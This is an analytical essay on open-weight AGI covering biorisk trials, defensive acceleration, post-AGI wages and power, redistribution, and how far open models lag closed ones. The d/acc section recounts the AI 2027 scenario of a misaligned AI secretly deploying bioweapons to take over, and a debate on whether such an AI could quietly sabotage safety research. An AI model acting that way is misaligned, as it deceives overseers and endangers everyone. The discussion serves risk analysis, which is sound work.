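The transcripts and surveys suggest why AI helped so little. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, probably because careful handwork is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

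These results count against the claim that by mid-2025 a chatbot could give an ordinary person a virologist's skills. They can't exclude a smaller effect that would still matter, and a terrorist group might be satisfied with a doubling of its odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but hardly anyone in either group did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

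The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack and some of the ways AI might help. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They were novices, so the results are weak evidence about trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do, and noted that better biological models had appeared since the trial.

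The models have improved a great deal since then, and no published trial of the same kind appears to have tested the models of 2026. An AGI would by definition make far fewer of the intellectual mistakes that held the participants back. It might not help much with their poor manual skills, unless they could send the work to an automated laboratory. So an optimist can reasonably cite the trial to argue against restricting the open models of 2025, but it is very weak evidence that an open AGI would be safe.

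### Defensive acceleration

Buterin has a different reply, which accepts that AI may be extremely dangerous. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that make defence easier. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential, the last because he wants some technologies to advance faster than others. He set out the idea in his late 2023 essay on techno-optimism and discussed it at length with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In January 2025 he restated it in a blog post that, as Bitcoinist reported, also called for openness, liability rules and regulatory safeguards.

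In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he applied it to the disaster in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its pessimistic ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 fills the world with factories, secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin's main criticism was that the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

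He proposed fighting a pandemic with cleaner air (through filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light), tests that quickly tell people they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guessed that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warning by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would instead infect about 0.83 on average, and the outbreak would die out. Sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment would also make it hard for a virus to spread around the world unnoticed.

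The arithmetic is encouraging, but the factors multiply fully only if the measures work independently and nearly everyone has them. Buterin offered the numbers as rough guesses. He thought a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose, but he didn't claim that people would survive such an attack unharmed.

These defences would fail if the attacker could switch them off or persuade people not to build them. Buterin wanted local authorities to run physical security with technology they could inspect, so that a hostile AI couldn't take control of all of it at once. He also argued that computer security will ultimately favour the defender. An AI that finds bugs helps the attacker if only the attacker has it, but if everyone has one, developers can find and fix the bugs before they release their software.

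PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI, gives the usual reasons for doubting this in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to find them all, and installing repairs takes longer than attacking. Buterin's proposal avoids much of this delay for new software because the repairs come before release, but it doesn't help hospitals and power stations until someone replaces the old software they run on. He admitted that his view was more optimistic than mainstream expert opinion.

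He wanted people to have AIs on their own devices that were "explicitly loyal to them" and could help them resist manipulation by warning them about scams and propaganda. Someone targeted by a superhuman persuader could then have its claims analyzed by an AI that was only slightly less superhuman. Since equipping everybody might take too long, he suggested starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. This proposal depends on open models more than any of his others, because people have more reason to trust an AI that a company can't alter remotely.

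Buterin concluded that an "open source bad" attitude becomes riskier if defence is possible. He thought defence was hopeless mainly in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so spreading technology helps keep the balance. But he refused to say that speeding up frontier AI is good merely because it is done in the open. He wanted superhuman AI to arrive later, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he called his arguments speculative. He gave a good reason to distrust a monopoly on AGI, but he did not argue for publishing an AGI as soon as it is built.

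### Whether the defences would come in time

Kokotajlo replied point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed with Buterin about openness and the danger of building a single dominant AI, and he accepted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. He also agreed that a well-prepared rival could defeat any particular method of attack, but he doubted that such a rival would exist.

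In the pessimistic ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can hand out loyal personal AIs. Academics or small companies might find a method in 2028, but by then the leading company's AI could obstruct them with regulation and distractions. It could also drive rival companies out of business or arrange a merger. Kokotajlo thought the defenders probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead. He said he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of each other, but he expected any company that took the trouble to align its AI to fall further behind than that.

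Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought a six-month delay was acceptable because a takeover would take years, and so would building defences. He also questioned whether a misaligned AI could sabotage defensive research unnoticed. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences, get a separate list from human experts and investigate any good idea the AI had left out. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Employees would disagree about whether this was sinister, as people do today about whether OpenAI's failure to pioneer better corporate governance is suspicious. Davidson admitted that the company was unlikely to carry out the checks he had described.

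Abram Demski raised the related problem that the defences in the scenario would all come from AI, and that the best AIs would all be on the same side. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help if they trained their models on similar data with similar methods. Open release might not provide variety either, since a million copies of one open AGI could share the same hidden flaw.

Kokotajlo disagreed most clearly with Buterin's slogan that defenders should "armor the sheep" and hunt wolves less. He preferred armour where it was practical, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thought that attack generally beats defence in AI in the way that matters, and wanted governments to regulate AGI together.

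Much of Kokotajlo's reply assumes that the leading AIs are secretly disloyal, which Belrose and Pope consider very unlikely. If they are right, nobody has to worry that an AI will sabotage the air filters, and Buterin's programme becomes much more practical. But the defences could still be late even if the AIs are loyal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the psychosis that chatbots seemed to have caused in some users. He added that even Covid had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

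That objection applies even if every AI does exactly what its user asks. Someone has to pay for the filters and sensors and install them in millions of buildings, and people rarely do this for a danger they haven't experienced. Buterin expected advanced AI to make the work much faster. But a malicious user could download an open AGI on the day of its release, when most of it might not have begun.

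## Work, income and power after AGI

Neither Belrose nor Pope seems to have published a detailed account of how people would live once AI does most of the work. Belrose told Wright that AI might take her job within two years, and Pope warned that money would buy extremely loyal intelligence, but neither explained what people without money would live on. Most adults get most of their income by working. An AI that did the same work for less would threaten both that income and the bargaining power that comes with it.

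In a draft scenario that its writer posted online for criticism, four to six technology giants dominate frontier AI, but competition and common open-source alternatives let everyone have a personal superintelligence for almost nothing. The writer still did not expect income to be spread evenly. Ten to twenty "superstar" firms produce most of the new growth in each major region, with perhaps one to three of them in an industry such as American healthcare. A firm with a couple of hundred employees might take in billions. Individuals have superhuman models too, but they can't match these firms at using AI on a large scale, just as anyone can open an online shop while most of the trade goes through Amazon. The writer expected productivity to rise much faster than wages, as it did early in the Industrial Revolution.

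### Prosperity without wages

Matthew Barnett has given one of the most optimistic answers. He used to work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work as soon as possible. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* recommends his essay on pauses, but that doesn't make him a member of her group.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but would also make most people vastly better off. Both can be true because people also get income from investments, rent, pensions and welfare payments, all of which could be much larger in a fully automated economy.

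Barnett and colleagues use child labour as their historical example. Farming families once needed their children's work, sometimes from the age of five. Machines then made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments set up schools and outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect something similar for adults, and think that future laws may treat human labour as inhumane. They add that rich countries have raised public social spending from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now.

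The comparison with children leaves out their parents. Children could stop working because adults who loved them were earning more. If no human earns much, either the state or whoever owns the machines will have to provide for people as parents did for their children.

Barnett and colleagues suggest Qatar as a model. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, while citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension worth more than $5,700 a month. After full automation, they suggest, all of humanity could live like Qatari citizens, with trillions of robots and digital workers in place of the migrants. They consider a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate. If American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. Those payments would depend on the growth occurring, because they would cost roughly $40 trillion,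 more than the whole American economy produces today.

Qatar's citizens live well on other people's work, but they had a claim on the state before the gas money came in, and most of the people who do the work have no such claim. Whether humanity ends up like those citizens after AGI depends on who holds the claims to the machines.

Barnett and colleagues expect even a little capital, such as some shares or a house, to pay for a comfortable retirement. They admit that people with nothing but their wages could live dreary lives or even starve, though they think this risk is quite small in rich democracies. They also expect fusion power, treatments that reverse ageing, and goods that nobody can yet imagine.

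### How wages could fall

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett bases his argument about wages on diminishing returns. On a farm with one field, a second worker adds a lot to the harvest, but a hundredth adds almost nothing. In a competitive market, employers pay workers roughly what one more worker would add, so a large increase in the number of workers lowers everyone's pay. AGI could have the same effect because its owners can copy it.

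He used a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how an economy turns labour and capital into output. A simple version is:

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital (such as factories, machines and data centres), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If α is one third, the other two thirds of income pays for work and is called the labour share.

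Suppose that AI workers can replace people perfectly and that there are soon nine of them for every human worker. Total labour is then ten times as large, and output rises by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. Each worker's wage is two thirds of output divided by the total number of workers, human and AI, so it falls to 4.6/10, or 46% of its old level. The table sets the original output at 100 and also shows what happens if capital grows tenfold.

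| | Before AI | Labour ×10, capital unchanged | Labour ×10, capital ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 464 | 1,000 |
| Wage of a human worker (old wage = 100) | 100 | 46 | 100 |
| Income from human work | 67 | 31 | 67 |
| Income of the owners of AI and other capital | 33 | 433 | 933 |
| Human labour share | 67% | 7% | 7% |

When capital catches up, human wages fully recover, but people still supply only a tenth of the labour and receive a tenth of labour income. The wage is therefore the relevant measure for concerns about poverty, while people's share of labour income is more relevant to concerns about power.

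The illustration also supports Barnett's optimism about redistribution. With capital unchanged, human workers lose 36 units of income and the owners gain 400. A tax of a little over 8% on the owners' income would repay the workers in full. The difficulty is political, because the owners now receive 93% of all income.

Barnett doubted that capital could keep up forever, because the supply of land is fixed. If land earns 10% of income, capital 30% and labour 60%, then a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital on the same land raises output about 500-fold and halves wages. Doubling technology would cancel that loss, so the effect is slow and better technology could hide it for a long time. But Barnett argued that innovation must eventually end. In the Epoch AI article, he guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance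 within 100.

One critic argued that Barnett's formula should count AI as capital rather than labour. Power looms and trains also replaced workers, yet economists count them as capital, and wages rose. In the same illustration, ten times the capital with no extra labour would more than double wages. The critic expected AI to be that kind of tool for a long time. Programmers would head virtual teams, many more people would run companies staffed by AIs, and human doctors would keep their jobs because they need a licence, their mistakes can have serious consequences, and patients want to talk to a person. Once AIs could run the companies too, humanity would act as the board of directors for the whole economy.

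This is a believable account of the years before AGI, when AI can do some parts of a job but not others. Barnett was asking what happens when AI can do all of them, so it doesn't refute him. Also, a board of directors gets its authority from shareholders, so people would need to own the economy before they could direct it.

People often object that comparative advantage means there will always be work, because even if AI is better at everything, total output is highest when people do whatever they are least bad at. The critic agreed with Barnett that this argument doesn't show how much the work would pay. Hiring people might also cost more than it is worth. In a 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that companies would organize production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of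 economics, agreed, adding that one slow or unreliable human step could lower the quality of everything else.

### How fast the economy could grow

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft, the economist Tom Cunningham asked what standard economic models predict if AI can do every task that any human can, including physical work through robots. This definition of AGI is stricter than most. He assumed that there are initially 100 million AIs, all in the United States and each equal to a human worker, and that their number doubles every year.

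Cunningham wrote that doubling the labour supply would raise output by a third each year. With a two-thirds labour share, the formula gives about 59%, so his case is stronger than he claimed. Capital would then grow as well, and he expected output to roughly double every year soon afterwards. Land, energy and minerals would eventually limit this growth.

He considered the objection that businesses take decades to adopt new technology. Even if they closed only 3.5% of the gap between actual and possible output each year, growth would be fast. If possible output doubled every year, after five years it would be 32 times its starting level, and 3.5% of the gap would be more than the entire original economy. To prevent this growth, regulation would have to restrict output far more tightly than it does now, while the rewards for evading it kept growing.

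The calculation is a good reply to anyone who accepts AGI in Cunningham's sense and still expects ordinary growth. He was puzzled by a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts expected rapid AI progress to add only 1.5% to growth compared with slow progress. The calculation is weaker as a forecast, because doubling the number of AI workers every year requires more chips and power stations, and either would run short long before land did. Cunningham did not claim that this kind of AGI was near.

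### Human company as a scarce good

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, joined Trammell in the Patel interview and warned against confident forecasts. Two centuries ago, the economist David Ricardo feared that machines would take the jobs of his day and leave people unemployed. Machines did take most of those jobs, but people spent the savings on services, which created new jobs. Labour's share of income has stayed at about 60% through the automation since.

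Imas thought this could happen again through what he calls the relational sector, in which customers want a human involved. Besides ballerinas and baristas, this sector could include doctors. An AI might handle a doctor's paperwork, prescriptions and diagnosis, but the doctor still has a job if patients pay more to hear the result from a person.

In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more when they believed a person, rather than an AI, had made it. When they learned that there were 500 copies, bids for the human print fell a lot, while bids for the AI print didn't change. Imas concluded that buyers wanted a connection with the artist. The result supports his theory, but it also suggests that the extra value shrinks when an artist sells the same work to many people. Therapists don't have this problem because they sell their time, but they have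 few hours to sell.

Cunningham was doubtful, because people have been switching from human-made to machine-made goods for 200 years. They used to go to a local tailor, musician and furniture-maker, and now they buy from a catalogue and listen to recordings. He also pointed out that a preference for human service affects who earns the income but doesn't stop the output of everything else from doubling.

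Trammell agreed with Cunningham's conclusion but thought it could go either way. If people quickly get enough of everything machines can make, those goods become nearly worthless and most spending goes to other people. Something like this has happened with computing. The number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold, yet according to the economist Chad Jones, the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. A growing variety of goods could prevent this. Trammell imagined a Mongolian long ago reasoning that once machines had supplied all the yurts, yogurt and horses anyone could want, people would spend their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

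Patel, Trammell and Imas also discussed who would do the spending. Most people want fewer extra machines as they get richer, but a few seem never to have enough. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could turn his Meta shares into dividends and spend them on personal services, but would rather have Meta build more data centres. Trammell reasoned that such people will save more, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth. The economy would then mostly make what they want, and hardly any of their money would go to workers. Imas answered that rich people usually want admiration and end up building libraries, and that when they die, their heirs squander the money or foundations spend it. Death has been an important check on wealth, and the cures for ageing that Barnett hopes for would remove it.

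Imas said that economists don't know how much extra people will pay for human involvement in different services, or how demand would respond to much lower prices. Barnett's belief that wages will probably collapse depends on these unknowns, as does the hope that people will always work for each other.

### What free models would change

In the illustration with unchanged capital, AI workers produce 60% of all income. Part of that income goes to the developer of the model, and the rest goes to the owners of the chips, the power stations and the land under them. If anyone can download an equally good model, the developer can no longer charge much for its own, but open weights have no direct effect on what the owners receive.

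Open models may not make AI cheaper for users. If chips are scarce, their owners can raise the rent by about as much as the developer used to charge, so the money goes to them instead. If manufacturers can easily build more chips, competition lowers the rent and users keep the savings. The evidence from 2026 points towards scarcity. Patel said that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had since appeared, because smarter models had made its computing more valuable.

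A blog post, *AI will be massively deflationary* (2026), considers who keeps the profit when AI becomes a commodity. When a tractor replaces a team of people digging holes, investors at first assume that the tractor company will collect everything the diggers used to earn. The post calls this a fallacy because it treats the price of labour as if it were tied to its value. If several companies sell tractors, they have to undercut each other, and most of the savings go to people who want holes. Open models would put the same pressure on AI companies. This is the strongest economic argument for open models, and it doesn't depend on any theory about tyranny. However, lower prices do little for diggers who lost their jobs and weren't going to buy holes.

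Imas similarly distinguished electricity from social media. An electricity company supplies something everybody needs, but most of the benefit goes to its customers, and the company has no great political power. Social media are also everywhere, but the platforms kept the profits. He thought open models might determine whether AI resembles electricity or social media. If they stay six to nine months behind the best closed models, everybody will have AGI within months of its invention, and companies in every industry will profit from it. An ordinary investor could then share in the gains by buying a fund that holds the whole stock market.

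Trammell warned that if frontier AI is a commodity, no developer has enough of a lead to slow down for safety. He also argued that a safe lead is compatible with widely shared wealth, because the leading company could sell its shares to the public and let millions of people own it. Access to the technology is therefore separate from a share of the profits, and a country could have either without the other, though supporters of open models often treat them as one.

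Patel had come to think, partly for political reasons, that making AI a commodity was worth the added risk of misuse. The American government had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, against Anthropic. Such a threat is much easier to make when one or two companies are clearly ahead. The widely owned leading company that Trammell described would still be an easy target.

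### Power without labour

One essayist argued that capital will matter more than ever after AGI, though some people expect abundance to make money irrelevant. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, and his rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX far surpassed it. The best people are rare, hard to recognize, and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. AI would remove all three problems, because anyone with enough chips could copy an outstanding AI worker and have it work on whatever they like. People who start with talent but no money would lose the advantage that now lets a few of them overtake the rich.

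The essayist feared a comfortable society in which nobody born outside the ruling group could ever change anything, but didn't expect people to starve. If American billionaires gave only 1% of their wealth to foreigners, the gift would come to $500,000 for every person on Earth once that wealth had doubled 16 times. In a fast enough boom, this wouldn't take long.

The essay also explained why states might stop looking after their citizens. Since the Industrial Revolution, a strong state has needed educated workers and a prosperous middle class, so rulers have had selfish reasons to provide schools and allow some freedom. Workers could also strike. Feudal rulers had less need for educated people and mostly took what they could from their peasants. Once AI does the work and the fighting, a state that spends less on people and more on machines may beat one that doesn't.

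Gradual disempowerment is the wider process in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. It can happen even if AI is easy to control and every AI does exactly what its owner asks, because every decision to replace a person can make sense to whoever makes it. Trammell expected the customs that reserve law-making, judging and jury service for humans to be temporary, because political systems run by AI would outcompete the others once they were much more efficient.

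In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Jean-Paul Carvalho examined a future in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He called this a tail risk and thought AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

Barnett and colleagues do not think the rich could stop redistribution. Nearly all rich countries have progressive income taxes and large welfare programmes, even though the wealthy would gain from abolishing them, and researchers have found that campaign spending only slightly affects how people vote. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) similarly pointed out that every developed country supports many people whose labour has little market value, especially the old. Taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes any of them who cheat, and no law of nature prevents this from continuing.

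These are good reasons to doubt that welfare would vanish overnight, but weaker evidence about a world in which nobody's labour has much value. Pensioners used to work, and their children still do and pay taxes that governments need. Nobody has tested whether a state stays generous when it needs hardly any of its citizens. The essayist also noted that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, where people can at least vote for their share.

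Owning capital may not protect people after AGI, because a share is only a legal claim. It pays a dividend only as long as courts, police and company managers honour it, and after AGI all of these might be AIs answering to someone else. A shareholder who can't understand what the company does, and whose labour the company doesn't need, can do little if the people in charge change the rules.

Open models may help redistribution by protecting democracy, which is a better argument for them than any claim that they make AI cheaper. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Alexander's blog, considers a world in which several big AI companies hold each other in check, or in which many smaller institutions have open-source AIs. In either case, nobody could easily gather enough powerful allies to overthrow the government, so the normal democratic rules would survive. Voters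 who tolerate great wealth today might then be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and tax them. But the smaller institutions would need a lot of computing power as well as the models, and a stalemate among a few large companies would protect democracy equally well without open weights.

### Transfers, shared ownership and computing power

Trammell and Ho arranged the main proposals by how much control over capital they give people. Under a universal basic income, the government sends everyone cash, and citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund buys shares on behalf of the whole population, so the state receives dividends and can vote as a shareholder even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals, who collect the dividends and cast the shareholder votes themselves.

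Imas worried that basic income would make people dependent on whoever is in power, because a new government could stop the payments, whereas people own their labour. Shares would give them a property right, but somebody would have to choose which shares. The government might give everyone a stake in Anthropic when an unknown robotics company ends up making all the money. Trammell thought that buying a broad range of companies was still fairly easy, since private companies account for well under 20% of the total value of American firms, excluding the smallest, and OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public before long.

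It might be simpler to give people cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho considered three reasons for the state to get involved in share ownership. People might save too little because they are used to living on wages. A large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. And widespread ownership might protect everyone, including people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few owners of self-replicating drones to dominate the rest. They compared this last reason to the American founders' belief that widespread gun ownership would protect citizens from an oppressive state.

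Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal is to give each citizen some valuable equipment and a switch that can shut it down or even destroy it. People could then stop production as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho admitted that this might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be immensely dangerous, but it addresses the loss of bargaining power more directly than any payment does. If the models are open, the switch would have to be on the machinery, because the owner could replace any copy of a model that was turned off.

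Shares do little for someone who loses a job in six months, whereas a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, sets a minimum income as soon as it becomes law. Imas feared slow job losses more than a sudden collapse. Governments sent out money quickly during Covid, but when American telephone companies replaced their operators over about 20 years after 1920, no one declared an emergency, and many operators ended up in worse-paid work.

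Some proposals try to spread the source of income before it becomes concentrated. Speakers discussed this idea as "predistribution" in *Why UBI won't save us from AI*, the transcript of an October 2025 panel. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that grew partly out of the argument about capital, recommends protecting the world against AI catastrophes, putting AI in the hands of ordinary people, and making institutions more democratic. Its long-term plan is to align AIs directly with individual users and give everyone some control in the AI economy. Open models would be an obvious way to put AI in people's hands, and protection against catastrophes would weaken the security argument for centralizing AI.

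Open models would replace only those remedies that provide access to AI. A government that planned to include an AI assistant among its free public services could save the licence fee, but it would still have to provide the food, housing and medical care. A free model also wouldn't replace a basic income, since people would still need to buy food, or a share in companies that own factories and land. It might make shares in AI developers less valuable, which is another reason for a public fund to diversify its investments.

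An allowance of computing power would fit open models much better. If each human worker in the illustration received the earnings of nine AI workers and capital stayed unchanged, the worker's total income would be 4.6 times the old wage instead of 46% of it. The whole difference comes from owning the AI's output, which a free model without the hardware doesn't provide. The allowance would be worth less without an open model, because a company with the only good AI could charge a fee that took most of the gain. Governments would also have to stop people from selling their future allowances cheaply, as some do with other kinds of income.

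National schemes of this sort would probably exclude people in other countries. The essayist who wrote about capital doubted that even the United States would extend a basic income to foreigners, and poor countries have less to redistribute. Imas thought a country such as Nigeria could buy into a global stock fund and use open models at home. It might also skip a stage of development, he thought, as it did when mobile banking spread faster there than in Germany. Trammell advised such countries to start buying shares soon, and to do some retraining in case AGI takes longer. If nobody sends their citizens a share of the profits, cheap access to AI may be most of what they get, so open models could matter more there than in rich countries.

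## Whether open models will keep up, and who could run them

Open weights spread the power of AI only if open models are nearly as good as closed ones and people can afford to run them. In 2026 the best open models were months behind the best closed ones on most tests, but few people owned a computer that could run one.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, its researchers take the best open-weight model available and find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag. It averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and late May 2026.

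The "not significantly better" standard favors open models. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counts an open model as having caught up if that model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.60. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.45 five months earlier, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

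Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't test them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also said that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of those companies may run the models badly.

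The firm Artificial Analysis changed its index in October 2026, so that private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the score. The gap between the leading closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so the hidden material may not explain the whole change. The 12-point gap counted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, though it wasn't yet available to download. It scored 46, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 for the best models that people could download. Moonshot released the weights a week later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but the lead grew again in November, when PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put the new leader, Claude Fable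 5.2, at 65.

Willison's remark that open models can match closed ones is true of some tasks. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the Artificial Analysis tests, it scored 37% on very hard exam questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Open models may therefore have caught up for people who want cheap programming help, but perhaps not for scientists.

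The lag may be longer for cyber-attacks, one of the abilities people most fear in an open model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models on 70 short tasks, in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software, and published the results in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

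AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may be unable to keep a long plan going. Its tests of open models from 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

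More recent results give little sign that open models caught up quickly. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The tests differ, so these results don't prove that the lag has grown again since July.

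### What a lag of a few months means

An open model can trail closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model on cyber skills when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

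The length of the tasks a model can do makes the difference easier to picture. METR, a research nonprofit, scores models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. The following is only an illustration, because Epoch AI measures its four-month lag on a different scale. If task length doubles at a steady rate, then:

open model's task length = frontier model's task length × 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

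Suppose the frontier model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours. The table gives the length of task an open model could do.

| Task length doubles every | Open model four months behind | Open model seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 2 months | 4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 month | 1 hour | 7.5 minutes |

An open model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks half as long as the frontier model can if task length doubles every four months, but only one sixteenth as long if it doubles every month. So if AI begins to speed up AI research, open models could stay four months behind and still fall far short of the frontier. The lag might shrink, since open developers would have AIs doing research too. But their AIs would be weaker, and a company with more chips could run more AIs.

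Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, applied METR's measure to open models and estimated that they lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, by Mozilla's calculation, task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Followers can also learn from the leader but have less to learn as they catch up, which is a reason to expect the trend to stop short of the frontier.

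They do this partly by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen alleged that some Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but only if the follower has access to the leader's model. OpenAI now limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. If developers restrict AGI similarly, open models could lose one means of keeping up, and outsiders might be unable to measure the gap.

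The gap matters more when people use AI to compete with each other. Once an open model can diagnose a disease reliably, a patient loses little if a company has a cleverer one. But in a lawsuit, a financial market or a hacking contest, the result depends on who has the better AI. Pope wanted to prevent extreme, long-lasting gaps between the public's AI and the AI of the powerful. A four-month lag is short, but it could mean an extreme gap in capability if progress were very fast, and a new gap would open as soon as the old one closed.

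### The hardware

A model's weights have to fit in memory before anyone can use it at a reasonable speed. The space they need follows from the number of parameters and how precisely the computer stores each one:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at eight bits each. Storing them at four bits would halve that but usually loses some quality. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight data-centre chips, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

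Running Mistral Large 4 takes much less computation than its size suggests. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network with 128 specialized parts. Each step uses four of these and one shared part, so only about 52 billion parameters are active at a time. But the computer still has to keep every part in memory, because there is no way to predict which ones the next step will use.

This design lets a rich enthusiast run some very large models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* explains that each can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Together that gives a little over a terabyte, far more than an ordinary home computer has.

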